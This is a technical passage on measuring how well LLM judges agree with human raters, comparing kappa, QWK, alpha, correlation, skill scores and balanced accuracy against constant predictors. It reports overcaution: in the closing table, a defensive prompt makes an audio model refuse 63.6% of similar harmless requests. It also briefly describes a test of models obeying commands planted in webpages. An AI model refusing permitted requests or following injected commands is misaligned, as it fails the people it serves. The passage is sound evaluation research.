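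A negative HCA means that a judge did worse than the best constant. On the conciseness of Java summaries, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored −0.32, −0.35 and −0.42. Positive scores are harder to interpret without the constant's own score, especially when people agree only slightly better than random draws do. People agree that little on readability, where the judges' scores range from 0.61 to 1.13. He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 doesn't establish that a judge has better judgment than a person.

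### Tests for replacing a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with people into a yes-or-no decision. The test holds out each annotator in turn and measures the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the remaining annotators as that person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. The model wins against an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

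A constant prediction could pass this test on numerical ratings. Under the same model, if ratings are bell-shaped and single-rater reliability is below 0.5, a constant is closer to the other annotators than the held-out person is on more than half of the items. With enough items, this advantage becomes statistically significant. The allowance for cost lets a constant pass at somewhat higher reliabilities. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels.

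*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one human rating per item with the model's and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. The test doesn't require the same people to rate every item, and in 11 of the paper's 20 datasets they didn't. By default, a model passes if the test shows that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs.

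This test corrects for chance, which makes it harder for a constant to pass. If three raters have an alpha of A, calculated from squared distances, replacing one of them with a constant at the mean lowers alpha to A/2. If the test permits a 10% rise in disagreement, the constant could pass only if A were below about 0.17. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be little shared judgment for a model to preserve.

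### Items with several defensible ratings

Raters can disagree because of random noise, but also because an item has more than one reasonable answer. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, so even a single careful rater would accept either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Raters who must choose one answer in such cases may choose differently from a model, even if both consider the same answers reasonable.

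Guerdan and colleagues would rather have people and models mark every rating that could reasonably apply than choose only one. They compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with people's single answers. When the models were judged by whether they would filter the same comments as people who could mark both answers, Mistral Small was best and Claude was 30% worse.

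The human ratings behind this result are partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only single answers. Guerdan and colleagues modelled which other answers people would have accepted and varied that assumption. They recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions or, if single answers already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for a small part of the set. About 100 items were enough in their experiments.

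Accepting several ratings can also raise the score of a grader that gives every reply the same rating. If raters would accept either a 4 or a 5 for most replies, and a grader gets credit for any accepted rating, one that always gives a 4 will get credit for most replies.

### Experts and crowdworkers

All of these comparisons depend on who rated the outputs. Narayanan scored the SummEval summaries with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared its scores with both panels' ratings. Averaged over the four qualities, the model's scores correlate at 0.55 with the mean expert rating and at 0.04 with the mean crowdworker rating.

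The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't rating at random, but the experts' mean rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Using a more capable judge didn't help predict them either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times larger, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

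The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which is a problem if the scores are meant to compare systems. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or claim that either panel is right. "True quality" in the reliability formula is only what a panel's members agree on, and these two panels agreed on different things.

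## How other agreement measures treat a constant

Within-one accuracy gives a constant predictor credit for every label within one point of its prediction. Other measures either give it no credit or can't be calculated for it, though a few still give it a good deal. The table applies several of these measures to the invented set of 200 chatbot replies and its strict judge.

| Measure | Always 4 | Always 5 | The judge |
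|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 30% | 55% | 42% |
| Within-one accuracy | 93% | 85% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| Correlation | undefined | undefined | 0.69 |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 40% | 40% | 54% |
| Level-averaged within-one accuracy | 60% | 40% | 93% |
| Level-averaged MAE (lower is better) | 1.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
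| Skill score | −0.09 | −0.51 | 0.00 |

A constant does better than the judge on the first two measures and worse on the next seven. On the skill score, the judge only matches the best constant (4.3). The results differ because each measure is sensitive to different errors. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) finds a weakness in each common type of measure. Accuracy within a margin misses some kinds of error, MAE depends on the numbers assigned to the levels, and rank correlation doesn't measure whether the grader chose the right level.

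### Cohen's kappa and QWK

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the average agreement that would remain if someone shuffled the grader's scores among the items. For the judge, Pₒ is 42% and Pₑ is 28.4%, so kappa is 0.19. Shuffling has no effect on a grader that always gives a 5. Its Pₒ and Pₑ are both 55%, so its kappa is zero.

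QWK uses the same shuffle but counts squared distances:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference) ÷ (mean squared difference after shuffling)

The judge's mean squared difference from the labels is 0.97, and shuffling would raise it to 2.42, which gives a QWK of 0.60. A constant again gets exactly zero, whatever its level and however skewed the labels are. Kumar, Mathias and colleagues (2021), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, give this as one reason for using QWK to evaluate essay scoring. They note that giving every essay the mean or most common score can reach an accuracy of 60% or more, with a kappa of zero.

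The judge's QWK is three times its kappa because most of its errors are off by only one level. QWK can therefore be high even when few ratings match exactly. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, found that QWK also depends heavily on the number of levels in the scale. When they merged essay marks from a 1-to-40 scale into fewer and fewer levels, down to three, QWK fell more than any other measure they tested. QWK values from scales of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable.

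QWK can also be written in terms of the covariance, which measures how far the grader's scores rise and fall with the labels:

QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of scores + variance of labels + offset²)

An offset lowers QWK by increasing the denominator. Without its offset of −0.55, the judge's QWK would be 0.69, which is 0.09 higher.

A QWK above zero means that a grader's scores tend to rise with the labels, but the grader can still be less accurate than a constant, as most graders were on HelpSteer2. If the scores have the same mean and spread as the labels, QWK equals the correlation, and both must exceed 0.5 for the grader to beat the best constant on squared error.

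The second form of QWK helps to explain a puzzling result in the literature-review scores from Wang, Makarova and colleagues. Llama-3 came within one point of assessor F's score for grammar on 91% of the reviews, but their QWK was only 0.05. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.1, so the QWK was low because Llama-3's grammar scores had little to do with F's, and not just because the chance correction is large when scores are bunched, as F's were around 7. On the choice of source material, the same pair agreed within one point on 97% of the reviews, with a QWK of 0.50 and an implied correlation of about 0.6. Within-one accuracy was just six percentage points higher for source material, where Llama-3 followed F's judgment fairly well, than for grammar, where it hardly did.

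### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement and subtracts the result from 1. Researchers often use it for panels because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from everyone's pooled scores, so both may come from the grader or both from people.

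This pooling gives a constant a slightly different result. A constant at the mean label gets an alpha of about zero, and any other constant gets a negative alpha. If the labels have variance V and the constant is a distance d from their mean, then on a large set:

alpha ≈ −(d²/2) ÷ (V + d²/2)

On the 200 replies, always giving a 4 gets an alpha of −0.04, always giving a 5 gets −0.20, and always giving a 3 would get −0.46. When the labels hardly vary, even a small offset from them can make alpha strongly negative. Haldar and colleagues found negative alphas for fluency on SummEval, where most of the experts' scores were at the top of the scale. Those alphas may therefore reflect different standards more than opposite rankings.

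### Correlation and a narrow range of quality

Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A constant has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation is undefined, and rank correlations have the same problem. If a rule's scores are almost constant, the correlation can be calculated but is unstable. Suppose a rule gave a 4 to 199 of the replies and a 1 to a single reply that people had also labelled 1. That one reply would give the rule a correlation of 0.24 with the labels.

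Correlation also ignores the offset. If the judge lowered all its scores by another full point, its correlation would remain 0.69. Yannakoudakis and Cummins therefore advise against using correlation as the main measure for essay scoring, where a student needs the right grade as well as the right rank. They recommend reporting a rank correlation alongside a measure of agreement, because the two together help diagnose errors. A grader that ranks essays well but agrees poorly with their marks may only need its scores adjusted.

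A ceiling effect lowers correlation because it narrows the range of quality in the set. The grader's errors stay about the same size while the differences it has to detect get smaller. If the relationship is linear and the scatter is equal along the scale, the correlation in the narrower set is

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full set and u is the ratio of the narrower standard deviation of the labels to the full one. A grader with a correlation of 0.8 on a varied set would drop to 0.55 on a set with half the spread, and to 0.32 on one with a quarter of it.

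The invented judge shows an even larger drop. Removing the 30 replies that people labelled 3 or below leaves 170 fours and fives, with the judge's scores unchanged. Its correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and its QWK from 0.60 to 0.20. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.42, but the actual figure is lower because the judge separates fours from fives less clearly than it separates threes from fours.

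Very poor items have the opposite effect. Adding 20 blank replies that the judge and the human raters all score 1 would raise the correlation from 0.69 to 0.82, although the judge would be no better at scoring the original 200. A correlation therefore depends on the range of items as well as on the grader.

### Comparing pairs of items

Another approach is to check whether the grader puts each pair of items in the same order as people did. The 200 replies make 19,900 pairs, and people gave both replies the same label in 7,928 of them, or 40%. Researchers have to decide how to count these ties.

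If a grader gets credit for giving equal scores to two replies that people tied, a constant is right on exactly the tied pairs, which are 40% of the total. Its accuracy grows with the ceiling effect. On SummEval, about 81% of the summaries have the top label for consistency, so people tied at least 66% of the pairs, and a constant would be right on all of those.

The judge's accuracy on this measure is 54%. It puts 8,039 pairs in the right order and matches 2,764 of the ties. Its largest group of errors is the 5,164 pairs that people tied and the judge did not. The replies in some of those pairs may differ in quality, since a five-level scale can't record small differences, but the measure counts all of them as errors.

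Pairwise accuracy, like a one-point band, can give a grader a higher score for using fewer levels. If the judge changed all its fives to fours, its pairwise accuracy would rise from 54% to 59%, because it would gain more matching ties than it would lose correct orderings.

Leaving out the pairs that people tied means a constant no longer gets credit for tying them. Of the 11,972 remaining pairs, the judge orders 67% correctly and 11% wrongly, and ties the other 22%. A constant ties them all, so it scores 0%, or 50% if a tie earns half a point. The result covers only 60% of the pairs and mostly measures how well the judge separates fives from all other ratings.

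### Giving each level equal weight

A constant does well on a skewed set because the common level dominates the average. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2009), in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, proposed calculating the error separately for each level of the human label and then averaging the results. With n levels, the level-averaged MAE is

(1/n) × (MAE on items labelled 1 + MAE on items labelled 2 + … + MAE on items labelled n)

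Macro-averaged MAE is the same as ordinary MAE on a set with equal numbers of items at each level. The best constant is always the middle of the scale, however skewed the labels are. On a five-level scale, its error is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5, or 1.2.

Baccianella and colleagues tested the measure on 15,763 TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Pisa and Rome, 79.5% of which gave four or five stars. They trained a model to predict the stars from the words of the review. The table compares the model with the best constant for each measure.

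| Rating predicted | Constant's MAE | Model's MAE | Constant's level-averaged MAE | Model's level-averaged MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.631 | 0.621 | 1.200 | 0.788 |
| Value | 0.756 | 0.847 | 1.200 | 1.085 |
| Rooms | 0.710 | 0.822 | 1.200 | 1.132 |
| Service | 0.796 | 0.818 | 1.200 | 1.111 |

On ordinary MAE, the model barely beats a constant on the overall rating and does worse than the constant on value, rooms and service. On level-averaged MAE, it beats the constant on all four. Both results are valid, so the choice depends on the goal. The constant is better on those three ratings for minimizing error on a typical review, while the model is better for finding unhappy guests.

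Baccianella and colleagues add that the choice of measure affects how developers build graders, as well as how they rank them. If a developer tunes a grader's settings to minimise ordinary MAE on a skewed set, the resulting grader may behave much like a constant. A contest to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, described in *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), used level-averaged MAE because its data were imbalanced.

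The same averaging works with a tolerance band. The judge is within one point on 82% of the fives, 92% of the fours, 94% of the threes and all of the twos and ones, for an average of 93%. A constant 4 is within one point on three of the five levels, so it averages 60%. Averaging by level removes the effect of the skew, but the constant still benefits from the one-point band, as it would on any five-level scale. For two classes, level-averaged exact accuracy is called balanced accuracy, and a constant always scores 50%.

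The drawback of averaging by level is that a few rare items count heavily. In the invented set, the six replies labelled 1 make up a fifth of the result, so each counts about 18 times as much as a reply labelled 5. If the judge missed two of those six by more than a point, its level-averaged accuracy would fall by almost seven percentage points. One careless human label at the bottom of the scale can therefore distort the result, and a level with no items has no accuracy to average.

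Some researchers weight the levels by how common they are, so the skew in the ratings affects the score again. In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) reported QWK and weighted F1 for models that rated school essays as weak, fair or strong. F1 combines the share of a level's essays that the model finds with the share of its picks for that level that are correct, and weighted F1 averages this over the levels by frequency. For the content of the essays, Gemma-3 12B scored higher than Llama-3.1 8B on weighted F1 (0.59 against 0.49) but lower on QWK (0.09 against 0.22). A rule that called every essay "fair" would also score 0.59 on weighted F1 if 71% of the essays were fair.

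### Skill scores

A skill score puts the constant directly into the formula:

skill = 1 − (grader's mean squared error) ÷ (best constant's mean squared error)

A perfect grader has a skill score of 1, the best constant has a score of 0, and a grader with larger errors than the constant has a negative score. On the 200 replies, the judge and the best constant (the mean label, 4.3) both have a mean squared error of 0.97, so the judge's skill score is 0.

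That seems harsh for a judge with a correlation of 0.69, but the skill score can be split into three parts that show where the judge loses:

skill = r² − (r − s_g/s_h)² − (offset/s_h)²

Here s_g and s_h are the standard deviations of the grader's scores and the human labels. The first term, r², is the skill the grader could reach with perfectly adjusted scores. For the judge, this is 0.47. The judge loses 0.16 of this because its scores are too spread out given how closely they follow the labels, and 0.31 because of its offset.

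Adding 0.55 to every score would remove the offset and raise the judge's skill to 0.31. Then multiplying each adjusted score's distance from the mean by 0.63 would raise it to the full 0.47. Neither change affects how the judge ranks the replies. A developer can make both with a small sample of human labels, but should measure the result on different items.

The skill score is well suited to deciding whether to use a grader's scores as they stand, but less suited to judging whether they contain any information about the replies, because an offset can hide that information, as it does here. Like correlation, the skill score also depends on the range of quality in the set. Including the 20 blank replies would raise the judge's skill from zero to 0.51 without any adjustment to its scores.

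### High agreement with low kappa

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases in which two raters agreed on most items but had a low kappa. This became known as the kappa paradox, and it led many people, especially in medicine, to distrust kappa. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes long-standing unhappiness with the measure among clinicians and researchers, and calls for extensions and adjustments.

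Yannakoudakis and Cummins use a system that passes or fails essays to illustrate the problem. In one set of 100 essays, 50 deserve to pass, and in another set of 100, 80 do. The system is right on 80% of the passes and 80% of the fails in both sets, so it agrees with the human marks on 80 essays in each. But its kappa is 0.60 on the first set and 0.49 on the second. They argue that a measure that changes with the mix of essays makes it hard to compare systems across sets, and they recommend against using Cohen's kappa at all.

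They also object to kappa's definition of chance, which assumes that a rater guesses on every item in fixed proportions, as a trained examiner does not. If two examiners pass 95% of a strong class, most of their agreement probably comes from reading good essays, and it seems unfair to subtract it as luck.

The two best-known repairs lower the estimate of chance agreement. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient assumes that a guess is equally likely to fall on any of the g levels, so Pₑ is 1/g. With two levels it equals prevalence-adjusted kappa, which is twice the agreement minus 1. Gwet's coefficient, called AC1 in its unweighted form, assumes that raters guess only on hard items. It estimates how common those are from how evenly the raters spread their scores:

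Pₑ = (1/(g − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

where πₖ is the average share of scores that the two raters put at level k. If nearly all the scores are at one level, Pₑ is close to zero and the coefficient stays close to the raw agreement.

### Repairs that give a constant credit

Both repairs bring back the problem that kappa solved. The table takes the example from Yannakoudakis and Cummins and adds a rule that passes every essay.

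| Predictor and set | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Brennan–Prediger | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, 50 of 100 should pass | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| System, 80 of 100 should pass | 80% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Always "pass", 80 of 100 should pass | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

On the second set, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient does not distinguish the system from the constant, and AC1 is higher for the constant. The constant passes every essay, so all its scores are at one level, which under the AC1 formula implies that few essays were hard and there was little guessing.

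Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend AC with quadratic weights for longer scales. In a footnote, they say they would like a measure to penalise a trivial system that always gives the most common score, but AC also fails to do this on the 200 chatbot replies. Always giving a 4 gets 0.88, while the judge gets 0.83.

Another of their examples supports kappa more than they suggest. Two systems grade 100 essays, 80 of which deserve to pass. The first agrees with the human marks on 40 essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while the second agrees on 65 and has a kappa of zero. Their objection is that the system with higher agreement gets the lower kappa. But the second system passes 75% of both the essays that deserve to pass and those that don't, so it does no better than a rule that passes three quarters of the essays at random. The first system is far too strict, but every essay it passes deserves to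 pass.

Their simulation raises a similar issue. They generated 5,000 scores on a five-point scale and moved a quarter of them by two points to imitate a system's errors. As they bunched the original scores closer to the middle, QWK fell, although the system was still right 75% of the time. They count this against kappa, but the fall was reasonable. The system's mean squared error was always 1, while the mean squared error of a constant set at the mean score is the variance of the original scores. Once their standard deviation was below 1, the constant had the smaller error.

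The appropriate correction depends on what its users already know about the raters. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, concluded that for two-class tables, one can choose between chance-corrected measures only by considering the setting in which the raters worked. With two trained examiners, it may be safe to assume that both read the essays, and AC1 then describes their agreement without treating most of it as luck. With an untested grader, users don't yet know whether its scores depend on the content, and they can't find out from a measure that assumes they do.

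A grader's kappa still depends on the mix of labels in the set. In the pass/fail example, the system recognised each class as accurately in the second set as in the first, but its kappa fell from 0.60 to 0.49. The lower kappa correctly reflects that 80% agreement is weaker evidence on the second set, where a rule that gave every item the same label would have matched the system's accuracy. Kappa also becomes imprecise when almost every label is the same, because it then depends on a handful of exceptions.

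The remedy is to change the set. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends that anyone planning a reliability study balance the positive and negative cases if they can influence how many of each it includes.

### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues found an extreme case of a uniform set when they tested 21 judges on RewardBench, a collection of paired responses in which one is marked as better. The standard loading program put the better response first in every pair, so a judge that always chose "A" would have been right every time. Kappa was zero for every judge. Here the human labels were constant, rather than the grader's answers. Shuffling identical labels doesn't change how often a judge agrees with them, so even an excellent judge can't get a kappa above zero.

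Norman and colleagues fixed this by randomising the order of each pair. The judges' kappas then ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The table shows exact agreement and kappa for five of the judges on RewardBench, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers labelled with experts' preferences, and JudgeBench has 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
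|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, κ 0.51 | 96.4%, κ 0.84 | 95.6%, κ 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, κ 0.49 | 95.6%, κ 0.88 | 94.3%, κ 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, κ 0.47 | 66.4%, κ 0.28 | 89.2%, κ 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, κ 0.41 | 64.5%, κ 0.29 | 82.9%, κ 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, κ 0.38 | 69.6%, κ 0.37 | 90.1%, κ 0.80 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than exact agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and argue that exact agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They recommend making a chance-corrected measure the headline figure.

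The recommendation is sound, but correcting for chance can't account for the whole gap on MT-Bench. The set allows three answers (A, B or a tie), which Norman and colleagues describe as balanced. That would put chance agreement at about a third, so an agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the reported values of about 0.5. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it.

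A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Exact agreement leaves out comparisons that people rated as ties, while kappa appears to include them. A judge that rarely calls a tie would therefore have a much lower kappa, with no loss in exact agreement. For example, if people tied 15% of the comparisons and a judge never did, 84.9% agreement on the rest would correspond to a kappa of about 0.51, the value reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On RewardBench, which has two balanced answers and no ties, the kappas are close to what chance correction alone would give.

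The choice of items changes the comparison between judges more than correcting for chance does. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B are less than one point apart in exact agreement on MT-Bench and 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Their kappas differ by 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.56 on JudgeBench, so reporting kappa for MT-Bench alone would still have hidden most of the difference between them.

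## Safety graders when harmful cases are rare

Many safety graders only decide whether an output is safe or unsafe. With two labels there is no tolerance band, but a grader that labels every output safe can still look accurate because most outputs are safe.

In the invented set of 200 chatbot replies, people rated 14 as "bad", meaning a 1 or 2. The judge flags 13 of these, plus 12 replies that people rated 3 or 4, so it is right on 187 replies, or 93.5%. A rule that never flags anything is right on 186, or 93.0%.

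The judge and the "never harmful" rule differ only on the 25 replies that the judge flags. The judge is right about 13 of them and wrong about 12, so it grades one more reply correctly than the rule does. Any grader with two labels is more accurate than the rule only if more than half of its flags are correct. Only 28% of Finley's tornado warnings were correct, so his forecasts were less accurate than always predicting no tornado.

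The judge catches 92.9% of the bad replies and passes 93.5% of the others, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 93%. The rule scores 50%, as would any rule that gives every reply the same grade.

Accuracy can also mislead a developer who is deciding which scores should trigger an alarm:

| Judge's scores that count as "bad" | Bad replies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
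|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 14 | 0 | 93.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7 of 14 | 1 | 96.0% | 75% |
| 1 or 2 | 13 of 14 | 12 | 93.5% | 93% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 14 of 14 | 58 | 71.0% | 84% |

Accuracy is highest when only a 1 triggers an alarm, although the judge then misses half of the bad replies.

### How many harmful cases a check needs

Fourteen bad replies are too few to measure the judge's catch rate precisely. The judge caught 13, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to nearly 100%, so it might miss a third of bad replies or almost none. Even if it had caught all 14, the interval would start at 77%. The false-alarm rate of 6.5% is more precise because it comes from 186 replies, and its interval is about 3% to 11%.

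Adding 1,000 acceptable replies to the set would narrow the second interval but leave the first unchanged. How precisely a check can estimate missed harm depends on the number of harmful cases, not the size of the whole set. If the judge caught 93 out of 100 harmful cases, the interval would run from 86% to 97%. But if only 1% of outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 harmful ones.

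### A judge less accurate than the base rate

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a judge that did worse on safety risk than if it had given every output the same label. The test has 18 prompts that check whether a model can tell an instruction it should follow from text that only looks like one. For example, a model asked to summarise a webpage should not obey a command written on that page. Three small open models answered every prompt, producing 54 outputs. Reynolds labelled these on several criteria, and then GLM-4.7-flash, one of the three models, labelled them as a judge.

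| Criterion | Judge's agreement with Reynolds | Share with the most common label | Cohen's kappa | Rarer labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risks |
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |

A grader that always answered "no risk" would have matched Reynolds on 79.6% of the outputs, seven percentage points more than the judge did. The high kappa for refusals depends on just two outputs.

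The judge didn't call all 11 risky outputs harmless, though. If it had, its kappa would be negative. A kappa of 0.14 is possible only if it gave at least four of them a label that was neither "no risk" nor the one Reynolds chose. It might therefore have done somewhat better if asked only whether each output was risky.

A simple rule-based check found policy violations better than the judge did. It gave high priority to 11 outputs, including all seven violations. This result may not hold for real harms, because the prompts use harmless stand-ins such as colour words and dummy secrets, which are easy to find with a text search.

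The judge had the unusual advantages of grading 18 of its own outputs and having the expected behaviour for each prompt in its instructions. Reynolds therefore repeated the test with three judges, two of them from outside the group being graded, and ran each with and without the expected behaviour in its instructions. The repeat covers policy compliance, task success and the causes of failures, but not safety risk. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published counts and could be off by about a point, because Reynolds labelled one output ambiguous.

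| Judge | Expected behaviour | Agreement on compliance | Violations caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | shown | 88.9% | 3 of 7 | 70% |
| GLM-4.7-flash | withheld | 87.0% | 3 of 7 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | shown | 72.2% | 5 of 7 | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | withheld | 70.4% | 4 of 7 | 66% |
| Mistral Small 24B | shown | 92.6% | 6 of 7 | 91% |
| Mistral Small 24B | withheld | 75.9% | 3 of 7 | 63% |
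| Always "compliant" | – | 85.2% | 0 of 7 | 50% |

When shown the expected behaviour, Mistral 7B is 13 points less accurate than the constant baseline but catches more violations than GLM-4.7-flash. Seven violations are too few to rank most of these judges, because each one moves balanced accuracy by seven points.

On task success, Mistral Small was the only judge to beat the constant baseline, with 77.8% agreement when it was given the expected behaviour. It never used the label "partial success" in that run, so it gained accuracy by dropping a distinction the test was meant to measure.

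Reynolds acknowledges the limits of this pilot. One person wrote the prompts, the expected behaviour and the labels. The 54 outputs come from only 18 prompts, so they aren't independent. The interval for the safety-risk kappa runs from −0.09 to 0.33, so the data can't show whether the judge did better or worse on that measure than a judge that always gives the same label. The pilot shows that a judge can reach 72% agreement without matching any of the risk labels, but it provides little evidence of how often safety judges fail this way.

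### Youden's J

Youden's J combines a grader's two rates in one number:

J = catch rate − false-alarm rate

The catch rate is also called sensitivity, and 1 minus the false-alarm rate is called specificity. W. J. Youden proposed J for medical tests in 1950, but Peirce had already applied the same measure to Finley's tornado forecasts. A perfect grader scores 1, and any grader that ignores the content scores 0 on average, whether it always gives the same label or flags outputs at random. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank graders in the same order.

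Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose judges by this measure. Their argument starts from a common use of safety judges, which is comparing how often different models produce harmful responses. If a share x of a model's responses is harmful, the judge will flag a share y:

y = catch rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

When the share of bad replies rises by some amount, the share flagged rises by J times that amount. The judge of the 200 replies has a J of 0.86. If 4% of one model's replies are bad and 8% of another's are, it will flag about 9.9% and 13.4%, so the measured difference is 3.5 points instead of 4. A judge that gives every reply the same verdict has a J of zero. It flags the same share of every model's replies, so the measured difference is zero.

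Collot and colleagues prefer Youden's J to accuracy and kappa because it doesn't change with the mix of labels, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They also see no need for kappa's correction for chance agreement when the true answer is known. But this second argument assumes the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for borderline safety cases.

In each of 100,000 simulated rounds, Collot and colleagues used different measures to choose one of three judges, then checked which judge ranked five models best. The judge chosen using balanced accuracy was the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. When violations were rare in the test set, accuracy became a much less reliable way to choose a judge, and balanced accuracy only slightly less reliable. But the simulated judges' catch and false-alarm rates were random numbers between 0 and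 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. Developers usually choose between judges that are more alike.

### Where balanced accuracy misleads

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many of a grader's alarms are right, a share called precision. The judge of the 200 replies would have a balanced accuracy of 93% at any harm rate if its two error rates stayed the same. Its precision would fall sharply as harm became rarer. For 10,000 outputs:

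| Share of outputs that are harmful | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 650 | 600 | 52% |
| 1% | 93 | 639 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 645 | 1.4% |

In the last row, staff who review every alarm would read about 70 outputs for each harmful one they found. If the system blocked those outputs automatically, nearly all of them would be harmless.

Balanced accuracy also depends on an assumption about how much each type of error matters. Collot and colleagues give an example with two judges and 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. The last column adds a rule that never flags anything.

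| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Precision | 32% | 41% | – |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

They conclude that A is the better judge and that accuracy would wrongly favour B. A judge that never flagged anything would score higher on accuracy than either. Whether A is better than B depends on the use. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation, so it is the better choice if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms.

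In this set, balanced accuracy weights one missed violation as heavily as 11 false alarms, because there are 11 times as many acceptable responses as violations. If only 0.1% of responses were violations, one miss would count as much as 999 false alarms. That weighting may suit a filter for instructions on building weapons but not one for mild rudeness. Reynolds makes a similar point about scores that combine wrongful refusals with wrongful compliance, since any such score implies a view of how serious each error is.

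Even for comparing models, a higher J isn't always better. False alarms add random variation to the measured rate, which makes small differences between models harder to detect. If y is the share of responses that the judge flags, its ability to detect a small difference depends on

J ÷ √(y(1 − y))

By this formula, judges A and B score almost the same, at 1.55 and 1.53. In Collot and colleagues' second example, the violation rate is 20%. One judge catches 25% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, while the other catches 20% with no false alarms. The first judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy (61% versus 60%), but the second scores higher on the formula (1.02 versus 0.88). An evaluation using the second judge would therefore need about a quarter fewer responses to detect the same small difference.

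The mix of harmless replies also affects the judge's measured accuracy. In the set of 200 replies, the judge wrongly flags 7 of the 16 replies that people rated three, 5 of the 60 rated four and none of the 110 rated five. A set with more threes and fewer fives would give it a higher false-alarm rate and a lower balanced accuracy, even with the same number of bad replies.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *SARSteer* how large this effect can be when the same measure is applied to models. They tested defences for models that take spoken requests. For each harmful request, they wrote a similarly worded harmless one, such as asking how to get an official bank statement instead of a fake one. Their "balanced refusal rate" averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it doesn't refuse.

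| Qwen2-Audio | No defence | With a defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| Refuses similar harmless requests | 21.6% | 63.6% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Balanced rate, similar harmless requests | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| Balanced rate, ordinary requests (calculated) | 80.4% | 93.7% |

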